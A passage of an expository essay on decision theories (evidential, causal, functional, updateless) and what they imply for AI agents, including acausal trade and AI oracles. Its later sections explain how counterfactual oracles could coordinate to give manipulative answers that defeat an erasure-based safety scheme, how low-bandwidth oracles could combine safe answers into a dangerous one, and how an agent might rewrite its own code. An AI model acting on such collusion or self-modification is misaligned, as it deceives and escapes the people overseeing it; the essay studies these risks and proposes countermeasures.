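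He concludes that, in general, each agent should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. An AI agent that accepted this argument would spend some of the resources within its reach on goals its designers never gave it, because it expected distant strangers to have those goals. Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that promoting such cooperation could worsen other risks from advanced AI, and cites Xu and Hubinger's work on myopia.

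It is hard to say which weights the agents should use. Oesterheld imagines three players who can send one another cake but cannot communicate.

| | Preference | Starts with | After one possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Vanilla is worth 2, strawberry 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
| Player 2 | Strawberry is worth 4, vanilla 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
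| Player 3 | Both are worth 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

The exchange benefits everyone, but so do infinitely many others, and the players cannot discuss which to choose. A player can't just decide that everyone should favour him, because players who reason as he does will each favour themselves. Treutlein proves that all cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. He suggests that they might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing the gains from a deal. But he shows that some groups could then do better by leaving the general compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

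The gains also depend on what each agent believes about the others. An agent that is certain everyone else shares its values has nobody to trade with. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two types of agent, and each type's utility grows with the square root of its resources. The gains are roughly proportional to the square of each type's confidence that the other exists, so halving that confidence leaves about a quarter of the gains. The gains fall more slowly if utility grows with the logarithm of resources.

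Oesterheld thinks that agents with very different values can use the same decision theory, which answers the objection that only near-copies, who would share our values, are correlated with us. Some agents may do the opposite of what we do, but he argues that learning of one agent who cooperated should still make us expect more cooperation, not less. Agents also can't all be opposites of one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. These are reasons to expect a positive correlation on average, but they don't show how large it is. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published Oesterheld's paper, does not list the subject among its current research priorities, according to its *Overview* of the work.

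### Dominance and riches

Causalists reject both the twin argument and the argument about distant civilisations because we cannot influence the other agents' choices and, whatever those choices are, we do better for ourselves by not cooperating. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents a related argument about a better-informed self. If you could see into the opaque box, you would take both boxes whether it was full or empty. Since you already know what you would choose with more information, you should choose it now.

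An evidentialist can agree with a causalist that an agent should take both boxes once it has seen what is inside, because its choice is then no longer evidence about the contents. But an agent that expected to look would also expect the predictor to foresee that it would take both, and would usually find the opaque box empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, it would expect about $11,000 if it looked and $990,000 if it didn't, so it would pay a great deal not to see inside. Causalists regard this as a serious fault, since the information is accurate and the agent could use it.

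One-boxers answer the dominance argument by asking why two-boxers aren't rich. In *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, Weatherson (2024) replies that for almost any two decision theories, there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. He describes a series of choices in which evidential agents predictably do worse than causal ones. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that writers often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes imagining an intervention, such as education, that makes a whole population follow a given theory, and measuring how well its members do. In Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on whether people received this education before or after the prediction.

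*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) considers predictors that could exist. In its experiments, a predictor uses statistical patterns among people to predict choices well enough that evidential decision theory favours taking one box. Neal thinks that taking both is clearly right in these experiments, and that defecting is right in the prisoner's dilemma under the usual assumptions. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that someone who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box. His realistic cases make two-boxing more plausible when the correlation is loose, but a statistical pattern among people is a much weaker connection than two computers running the same code.

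Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* argues against the causal rule without appealing to which agents end up richer. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has already filled the boxes. If it expected the agent to take one box, it put the $100 in the other, and if it expected the agent to take the envelope, it put $50 in each. Whatever the causal agent believes about the boxes, their expected contents add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more to it. It therefore takes a box, which is usually empty. An evidential agent expects next to nothing from either box and takes the envelope.

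Spencer then offers the agent a choice between playing this game and receiving $35. A causal agent that knows how it will play takes the $35, although it could have had $40 for certain by playing and taking the envelope. Spencer holds that a perfectly rational agent would never need to protect itself from its own choices in this way. He doesn't think every sure loss proves irrationality, because in some sequences each step seems reasonable when the agent takes it. His argument is also stronger against causal decision theory than it is for evidential decision theory, since an agent might need a third rule.

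### Medical cases and introspection

Evidential reasoning looks worst when an action is merely a symptom. Oesterheld discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a gene that makes people both chew gum and develop fatal throat abscesses more often. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people without it. If 90% of people who chew gum have the gene, compared with 10% of those who don't, then about 81% of chewers die, compared with about 20% of the others. Chewing is therefore bad news about a person's chances of survival, even though it improves them. Sjölander notes of a similar case about smoking that statisticians call this confounding.

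The usual defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, is that the agent can look inward. If the gene works by making people want gum, then someone who notices the desire has already received the bad news. Whether she goes on to chew tells her nothing more about her genes, so she should chew. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains this as conditioning on a variable that screens off the action from the disease. If t is what the agent has learned about itself, the condition is

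P(K | a, t) = P(K | t)

for every action a. The probability of each hypothesis is then the same for every action, so the far terms cancel just as they do for a causal agent. If the sealed program could read its own code and see that it was the kind of program that leaves messages, it would already know what this implied about the townspeople. It would have no further reason to write to them.

Oesterheld adds that a choice made through evidential reasoning about the study may not be evidence about the gene. The people in the study chewed gum or didn't for ordinary reasons, and someone who abstains because of a decision theory isn't much like them. These replies work less well for an agent that can't observe what influences its choices. If the gene changed how much a person valued gum without her noticing, her choice could still be evidence that she had the gene or lacked it, and an evidential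 agent might wrongly abstain.

But if introspection can remove the correlation with a gene, it might also remove the correlation with a twin. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, proposed that an agent in Newcomb's problem evaluate its options on the assumption that it has already decided. Vassend describes sophisticated evidential theories as imitating causal ones by finding the right things to hold fixed. A defender of cooperation can answer that the reasoning itself connects the twins. An agent doesn't know what it will conclude until it has finished reasoning, and its conclusion is news about its twin's. An agent that could predict its own choice perfectly beforehand would learn nothing from making it. How much weight an evidential agent gives to a distant region therefore depends partly on how well it can predict its own choice.

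### Bets on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised cases in which the causal rule seems to fail even though nobody is predicting anything. In the version that Kment gives, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It must decide whether to raise its arm. Proposition P is that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, makes it certain that the arm will stay down. The agent wins or loses money as follows:

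| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | +$1 | −$10 |

The agent can't influence P, which is about the past and the laws. If a causal agent gives P a probability p, raising its arm is worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10, so it raises its arm whatever p is. But raising the arm guarantees that P is false, so the agent loses $1. An evidential agent keeps its arm down and wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both think keeping it down is right. The case is a problem for causalists because they count a chance of winning $10 in the value of raising the arm, although the agent knows it can't win the bet that way.

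Adam Elga turned a related pair of cases into a formal dilemma. In the first, an agent raises its hand to bet on a deterministic theory of physics that it strongly believes. In the second, the same theory links its hand movements to the past as Newcomb's predictor links choices to boxes. Elga proved that, under his assumptions, no causal agent can both bet on the theory in the first case and make the two-boxer's choice in the second. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) replies that the proof assumes the agent evaluates both cases from the same starting beliefs. An agent that notices which option it is leaning toward should revise its beliefs about the past as it deliberates, so by the time it chooses, its beliefs may differ between the two cases. This removes the formal contradiction for a causalist who accepts that account of deliberation.

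Kment instead mixes evidential and causal decision theory. He tells an agent to evaluate each action by supposing that it happens and that everything the decision doesn't affect is as it actually is. In his view, if those unaffected facts determine what the agent will do, the agent should use the evidential rule, because the facts are compatible with only one action and learning the action reveals something about them. If they leave the action open, it should use the causal rule. An agent that isn't sure which is the case should take a weighted average of the two assessments, with weights that depend on how likely it thinks each case is.

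With a perfectly matched twin, for example, the evidential assessment favours cooperating by 1 unit and the causal one favours defecting by 1 unit. If the same weights apply to both actions, the agent cooperates when the evidential assessment gets more than half the weight. A program that knew it was deterministic, and that its code and inputs were already fixed, would use the evidential rule alone. Kment's compromise would therefore do little to keep such a program indifferent to places it couldn't affect. It also requires giving up the dominance argument in some versions of Newcomb's problem, which many causalists would refuse to do.

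### When the best act influences nothing

Vassend raises a different problem for the evidential view, one that needs no predictors or hidden genes. Suppose your computer works well but sometimes freezes, and you know nothing about repairing it. You might reason that leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, and that anything you tried would make it less likely, so you should leave it alone.

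Vassend argues that evidential decision theory cannot represent both steps of this reasoning. Suppose you think the computer has a 0.9 chance of working. That number must be an average of its chances given each thing you might do. If leaving it alone keeps the chance at 0.9 and every repair lowers it, the average is below 0.9 as long as you might attempt a repair, which contradicts your original estimate. Causal decision theory avoids this problem because the probabilities that the computer would work if you took each action don't have to average to 0.9.

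An evidentialist can still recommend leaving the computer alone, since the computer is more likely to work given that choice than given any other. Vassend replies that a decision theory should also explain why the choice is right, particularly when people lack exact probabilities. He adds that if evidentialists may use causal reasoning to justify whatever probabilities they like, evidential and causal decision theory no longer differ. His argument is stronger as a criticism of how evidentialists explain restraint than as a reason to expect an evidential agent to interfere.

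### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who thinks causal decision theory is probably right may still have reason to act on the evidential view. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should hedge, and that in a large universe far more is at stake under the evidential theory.

Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes contain medicine. The transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses if a 99% accurate predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone. For a causal agent, taking both boxes saves one more life. For an evidential agent, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives. An agent with 99% credence in the causal theory and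 1% in the evidential theory compares 0.99 × 1 with 0.01 × 8.8 and takes both boxes.

If many similar agents face similar choices elsewhere, taking one box is also evidence that they will save more lives. The causal stakes remain at one life, because the agent cannot influence the others. The evidential stakes would have to be 11.25 times larger to outweigh the causal ones, which requires only 1,025 other agents if the choice raises each one's probability of taking one box by 1 percentage point. An AI agent with 99% credence in causal decision theory could therefore act like a follower of evidential decision theory if it hedged between the two theories and cared about distant lives. If it placed no value on those lives, it would have no additional stakes.

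MacAskill and colleagues use cases with lopsided stakes to defend hedging. If taking both boxes would add only a stick of gum, but taking one would be evidence of saving a million lives, it seems reasonable to take one even if you doubt the evidential theory. In their own study, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to that theory. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a $5 book from the future that proves which theory is correct. With lives at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy it, although each theory on its own implies that you should save the $5 and act at once.

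"The Evidentialist's Wager" accepts that hedging has an unsolved problem. A rule for handling uncertainty about decision theories is itself a decision theory, and an agent can be uncertain about that too. The agent could instead follow whichever theory seems most likely, which would block the wager. But it can't use hedging to choose between hedging and this alternative without assuming the answer.

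Critics also question whether the agent can compare stakes between theories at all. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each outcome the same value under both theories, since the theories disagree about probabilities, not about how good it is to save a life. One objection is that this choice of scale favours the evidential theory from the start. Similarly, if we scaled total and average utilitarianism to agree about a world with one person, the total view would nearly always outweigh the average view, because giving each of n people one more unit of welfare would count n times as much on the total view as on the average view.

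The reply is that correlations can also lower the evidential stakes. Suppose an agent can take $10,000 for charity plus whatever is in an opaque box, or the opaque box alone, which contains $20,000 if a 99% accurate predictor foresaw that choice. The agent has an evil twin who faces the same choice with half as much money, always chooses the same way, and gives the money to a cause that undoes the charity's work. Taking one box is then worth only $4,800 more on the evidential view, while taking both is worth $10,000 more on the causal view. So a large universe doesn't guarantee that the evidential view will prevail. But MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare, so the reply won't satisfy a critic who distrusts arguments that let the size of the universe settle a dispute about rationality.

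They take the possibility that most correlated agents do the opposite of what we do more seriously. In that case, even the evidential theory would recommend taking both boxes, and the distant agents would still matter most to the decision. They consider it very unlikely that the agents who act as we do and those who do the opposite would almost exactly balance, which is the only case in which the causal theory would determine the choice.

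An agent could also resist the wager by giving the evidential theory no credence. The essay *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence* argues for this with a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner who fears termites receives a letter demanding money. An honest and accurate predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. Paying is then good news about the house, so an evidential agent pays, though the payment does nothing about termites. A commenter replied that rejecting every theory that fails on some problem might leave none, unless only fair problems counted. The author considers XOR Blackmail fair. Giving the evidential theory very little credence, rather than none, may not be enough to resist the wager. At a credence of a tenth of a percent, the wager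 in the medicine case would still work with about 11,000 correlated agents.

An infinite universe would contain infinitely many correlated agents, so the totals on both sides could be infinite. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing actions within larger and larger regions around the agent. The evidential stakes then grow without limit while the causal stakes stay the same, so any credence above zero in the evidential theory is eventually enough to favor the action it recommends. However, this method can conflict with the principle that one world is better than another if both contain the same people, some of them are better off in the first, and nobody is worse off.

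## Functional and updateless views: choosing for every copy and every predictor

A causal agent treats a distant copy's choice as a fixed fact, while an evidential agent treats its own act as evidence about that choice. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent should also follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even if this means accepting a loss for the sake of outcomes that never occur. Under either theory, a region that the agent cannot affect may still change what it does.

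### The output of a procedure

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and someone enters 6,288 + 1,048 on each, both will display 7,336. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same sum, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. It doesn't require a shared history, since humans and aliens could discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that agree. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours aren't connected in this way, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green calculator instead.

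An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an action. To compare two actions, it imagines the function returning each one, and changes everything that depends on the output, including its copies' choices and its predictors' forecasts. With A for the output and F for the far term, as before, a remote region contributes

Σ [P(K | do(A = a)) − P(K | do(A = b))] · F(K)

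to the difference between actions a and b. This is zero if nothing in the region depends on the function's output, however strongly events there correlate with the agent's act.

The evidential program in the sealed machine wrote the town a message because careful people are more likely both to write such programs and to prosper. An FDT program wouldn't write it, because a different output wouldn't change how careful the townspeople are. But suppose the town council had simulated the program and had built flood defences only if the simulated program wrote the message. The FDT program would then write the message, even though nobody will receive it.

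The same distinction separates Newcomb's problem from cases in which an act is only a symptom, such as the smoking lesion. This case resembles the chewing-gum case, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An FDT agent smokes, as a causal agent does, but takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky shows that the cases differ by asking which binding promises a causal agent would make in advance. It would promise to take one box before the predictor made its forecast, because the promise would influence the forecast, but it wouldn't promise not to smoke, because that promise would have no effect on the lesion.

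### Three operations on one graph

MacDermott and colleagues represent the theories as different operations on a mechanised causal graph. Such a graph gives each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how the first depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, two chains of arrows lead from that rule to the money:

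decision rule → decision → money

decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction → money

An evidential agent conditions on its decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the prediction, so information travels back up the first chain and down the second. A causal agent intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule itself, and the change travels down both chains. If D is the decision, R the rule, O the agent's observations and U its utility, the three quantities are:

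- EDT: E[U | D = d, O]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

The last formula leaves out the observations. A theory that evaluates decision rules this way is updateless, which makes a difference in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box if it foresees that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The other box always holds $1,000. Causal and evidential agents that see the million take both boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, they therefore seldom see it and expect only $11,000, like the agent that looked inside the opaque box before choosing. An agent that would take only the million if it were there, and the thousand if it were not, expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

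The twin prisoner's dilemma depends on a different feature of the graph. Suppose the rule is what one machine produced when it compiled the agent's code. Changing that product would leave the twin's alone. If the rule is instead how the code compiles everywhere, changing it changes the twin's rule too. MacDermott and his co-authors call a graph of the second kind logical-causal, and FDT uses such a graph. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

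| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT that uses its observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless CDT agent takes one box because its rule physically influences the prediction, but it defects against a twin because its rule has no physical influence on the twin's rule. So evaluating policies in advance isn't enough to make an agent act for the sake of a copy it can't affect. Only an ordinary CDT agent ignores both the predictor and the twin in all three problems.

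### Policies for situations that never arise

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had described a similar idea in terms of programs. An AI with source code S receives an input X and must choose an output. Dai treats the physical universe as a larger program that runs S in various places. Choosing an output for X determines what happens wherever the universe runs S on X, and wherever it runs a different program that always gives the same answers as S. The AI considers every program that our universe might be, and returns the output that makes them run best by its own standards. It doesn't use its observations to rule out any of these programs, though it can ignore programs that its output wouldn't influence.

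An updateless agent can still learn, because the policy it chooses in advance can give different outputs for different observations. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Its best policy is to give red a probability of 5/10 before the first draw and 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayesian updating would.

The theory differs from ordinary updating in the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet Omega again.

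| Policy | Heads (0.5) | Tails (0.5) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays the $100. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential agents keep the money once they know the coin landed tails, although both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss. Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega is right with probability q, the policy of paying is worth 5,000q − 50 dollars and the policy of refusing 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better when q is above 0.505.

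A symmetrical version of the game makes the updateless answer more persuasive to a sceptic who asks why an agent that knows the coin landed tails should care about heads. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays whichever way the coin lands is certain to end up $9,900 ahead, while one that refuses gets nothing.

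Readers of Nesov's post also imagined "No-mega", who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent initially expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) on average and refusing is worth $10,000p, so it should pay only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent's choice can therefore depend on the probability it once gave to a situation it now knows it isn't in. A designer would have to decide which earlier beliefs the agent should use.

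Dai's first version chose an output for each input separately. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of a later version, which evaluates complete policies. It gives each mapping f from inputs to outputs the score

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible history of the world and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent uses f. The agent finds the best mapping before receiving any input, then applies it to whatever input arrives.

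### Supposing a different answer

If an agent's function returns "defect" for some input, that output is a mathematical fact. Supposing that it returned "cooperate" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 had a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They think the largest open problem for FDT may be how an agent could learn from observation and experiment what depends on its output. People can test ordinary causes by assigning actions at random and observing the results, but nobody can run an experiment that changes what a mathematical function returns for a given input.

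The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes two problems with supposing that FDT recommends something it doesn't. Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked that way, supposing that it recommended two boxes would imply that the opaque box was empty, that it was full and that it contained a round square. If the agent instead keeps believing the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out, its probabilities no longer obey the usual laws.

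It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having a child would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he might not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So under FDT he should have a child, although his decision can't affect whether he was born.

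Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even if the conjecture is true. An FDT agent needs this skill only for narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's function had a different output. They add that a deterministic causal agent can perform only one physical act, so it also imagines impossible things when it compares its options. If the predictor is perfect, the causal agent imagines the predictor making a mistake.

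They illustrate the drawback of this with a story in which Death has perfectly predicted which of two cities a traveller will go to, and will be waiting there. For $1, the traveller can buy a truly random coin that would give him an even chance of escape. A traveller who follows causal decision theory and values survival at $1,000,000 declines the coin, because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice and so already acts as if his chance were at least even.

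This reply shows that FDT isn't the only theory that relies on impossible suppositions. But a causal agent has a general method for filling in the rest of the imagined world, which is to follow the causal arrows from its act. Nobody has a comparable method for the outputs of functions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as a practical substitute. It conditions on the decision rule, so it can use observed correlations, and it seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* likewise uses Bayesian beliefs about functionally similar agents. These substitutes make the calculation definite, but they make the agent rely on evidential connections again.

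A separate dispute is whether FDT gives good advice. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only after predicting that the agent will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay, so they are worth blackmailing. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, as long as the chance that the blackmailer would wrongly start the program against a refuser is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, refusing has an expected loss of $900, which is less than the $1,000 payment.

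Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse to pay, since the agent can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He also denies that FDT agents clearly do better, because an agent that has already received the threat does better by paying. A designer who wanted an agent to resist blackmail or cooperate with a twin could give a causal agent pride or concern for others without changing its decision theory.

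### Acausal trade

FDT and UDT can also recommend that an agent trade with another agent that is not its copy and that it cannot causally affect. Suppose each of two such agents can give up 1 unit to do something worth 5 units to the other, and each will help only if it predicts that the other will help too. An FDT agent compares the two possible outputs of its decision procedure. If the output is to help, its partner predicts this and also helps, so the agent gains 4 units overall. If the output is not to help, neither agent gains anything. A causal agent would plan to cheat at the last moment, but this doesn't work because the partner predicts that as well.

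The partner may not exist. If the agent assigns a 0.3 probability to a suitable partner existing, helping has an expected value of 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5 units, but at a probability of 0.1 the expected value is −0.5. The evidential cooperation that Oesterheld describes relies on agents reasoning similarly rather than on prediction, but both kinds of cooperation could lead an agent to spend nearby resources on distant strangers' goals.

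The agents also need compatible expectations. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* calls some beliefs about how agents' decisions are linked "self-confirming linkings", because they are true if the agents hold them. Whether two agents trade may therefore depend on what each believes about the link between their decisions.

If the agents are programs that can read each other's code, each may be able to prove what the other will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without being copies and without letting a defector exploit them. One such program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. When two of these programs play each other, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both will find the proof, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked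 this kind of cooperation by computer.

### An oracle that gains only when nobody reads it

An oracle, in this context, is an AI that can do nothing but answer questions. It can still affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which has no incentive to influence its readers. After each answer, a random draw occasionally causes an automatic system to hide the answer from everyone. The system waits to see what happens, then scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is

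I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², under which the best answer is the expected value of F.

Suppose the system erases 1% of answers. An answer that manipulated its readers would affect them only in the other 99% of cases, where the reward is 0 whatever they do. In the 1% where the reward can vary, nobody reads the answer, so it can't influence F. A lone causal oracle therefore gains nothing by steering its readers, and does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This assumes it can't tamper with the scoring system.

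Such a forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased answers but not for the ones people read. The method also works only for questions the system can score when nobody has seen the answer. An oracle can't usefully predict whether a treatment will work, for example, unless someone also tests the treatment when the prediction has gone unread.

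Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased. The first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. An oracle's decision theory matters when there is more than one oracle, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats it as a separate design choice from whether the oracle is counterfactual or myopic.

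### What two oracles could offer each other

Armstrong later argued that two counterfactual oracles could help each other. Each oracle is rewarded only when the system erases that oracle's answer, but people will usually still read the other oracle's answer. Each could therefore use its influence over readers, which doesn't raise its own score, to raise the other's.

To illustrate the incentives, suppose each oracle can either give an honest forecast or take part in a joint plan. If people read one oracle's planned answer, it leads to a world where its partner's planned answer scores 1 and an honest one scores 0. Otherwise, an honest answer scores 0.8 on average and a planned one scores 0. The system erases each oracle's answers 1% of the time, independently. The table gives the first oracle's average score when its own answer is erased.

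| | Partner is honest | Partner joins |
|---|---|---|
| First oracle is honest | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| First oracle joins | 0 | 0.99 |

Two FDT oracles with the same procedure compare the 0.8 they score if both are honest with the 0.99 they score if both join. Both join, and their makers get manipulative answers instead of honest forecasts. If both oracles are causal and each expects the other to be honest, neither joins, because joining alone scores 0. Armstrong counts a group of causal counterfactual oracles as safe. With these numbers, though, a causal oracle would also join if it thought its partner was more than about 45% likely to do so. The group's safety therefore depends on the oracles' expectations of one another as well as their decision theory.

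Armstrong's more surprising claim is that an FDT oracle can get a causal oracle to join it. Suppose each knows the other's code, and the FDT oracle has committed to joining. The causal oracle can't change that commitment, so it takes it as given, compares 0.008 for staying honest with 0.99 for joining, and joins too. The FDT oracle foresees this, so committing raises its own score from 0.8 to 0.99. It doesn't have to choose first, as long as it would join regardless and the causal oracle can tell. The causal oracle can't credibly commit to staying honest, because honesty would lower its score once it knew that its partner would join.

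The causal oracle never acts for the sake of something it can't affect. It responds to its partner's commitment as it would to any other fact about the world. It also has no reason to avoid harming its readers, because its answer affects them only when its reward is 0. The same indifference that made a lone oracle safe means that an oracle with a partner has no objection to the plan.

The argument assumes oracles capable enough to understand each other's code, find answers that fit together and heavily influence events through a single answer. If one team ran all the oracles, it could keep them apart more easily, but Armstrong is concerned about partner oracles that somebody else has built differently or runs with weaker security.

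### Keeping oracles from cooperating

One precaution is to finish scoring one oracle before another's episode begins. Another is to use the same random draw for every oracle, so that the system erases all their answers or none. No oracle would then get a reward while people were reading another's answer, and an oracle that joined the plan would score 0. But both precautions require everyone who runs such an oracle to cooperate.

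Armstrong also proposes a decision rule that a single team could adopt, which he calls anti-FDT. The oracle decides in two steps:

1. It supposes that its procedure returns a harmless default answer, such as a blank, wherever anyone runs or predicts it. It then works out what the other oracles would do.
2. It holds their answers fixed and picks its own best answer by ordinary causal reasoning.

If the first oracle's answer were blank, its partner would have nothing to gain from joining the plan and would answer honestly. The first oracle then compares 0.8 with 0 and answers honestly too. An oracle that follows this rule doesn't make acausal trades, and it defects against its own copy.

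A partner can defeat the rule by joining whatever the first oracle does, or by convincingly pretending that it would. The second step then favours joining, just as it did for the causal oracle. Armstrong answers that the first oracle must notice that its partner has no interest in joining if the first oracle gives a blank answer. It must also consider whether some earlier agent built the partner to be stubborn. The oracle would then have to recognise other agents' strategies even when they are disguised, and its makers may not know how to ensure that.

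The first step also requires supposing that the procedure returns a blank, which it doesn't in fact do, and FDT has yet to explain this kind of supposition. The resulting forecast of the partner may be wrong, since a capable partner would respond to the oracle's real answer. The oracle must know which oracle it is, and it has a reason to design successors that don't follow the rule. Armstrong doesn't recommend the rule for general use.

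The rule does not protect every kind of oracle either. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that its makers consider safe. People always read its answer, and its reward can depend on what they do next. Suppose the makers think 5 bits is a safe length but want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. If they ask two oracles for 5 bits each before they can check either half, the oracles could combine two harmless answers into a dangerous one. If the second oracle can see the first one's answer, they can do this with ordinary causal reasoning, because the first answer influences the second.

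## Whether a causal agent stays indifferent

A causal agent leaves a region alone as long as it follows the causal rule, remains certain that it cannot affect the region, and has nothing to gain from anyone there. Each of these conditions can fail while the agent is running. An agent that can edit its own code may replace the causal rule. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation may think it can influence whoever is running it. Outsiders may also offer an agent rewards for doing what they want.

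### Rewriting before the prediction

Suppose a program that follows causal decision theory will play Newcomb's game this afternoon, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time will study its code at noon. In the morning, the program can rewrite itself so that it will take only the opaque box. If it does, the predictor will probably foresee this and put $1,000,000 in that box, so the program's expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it leaves its code alone, it will take both boxes, and its expected payoff is $11,000. The rewrite would cause the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory favours rewriting by $979,000.

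By one o'clock, the program can no longer change what is in the boxes. Rewriting itself to take one box would now cost it $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so it keeps its code and takes both.

The same reasoning determines what successor the program would write in the morning. By the causal rule, the best successor takes one box if the predictor studied the code after the rewrite, and both boxes if the predictor worked from an older copy. The program therefore has no reason to adopt evidential or functional decision theory wholesale. A causal agent designing a separate AI to play on its behalf would build it to choose the same way.

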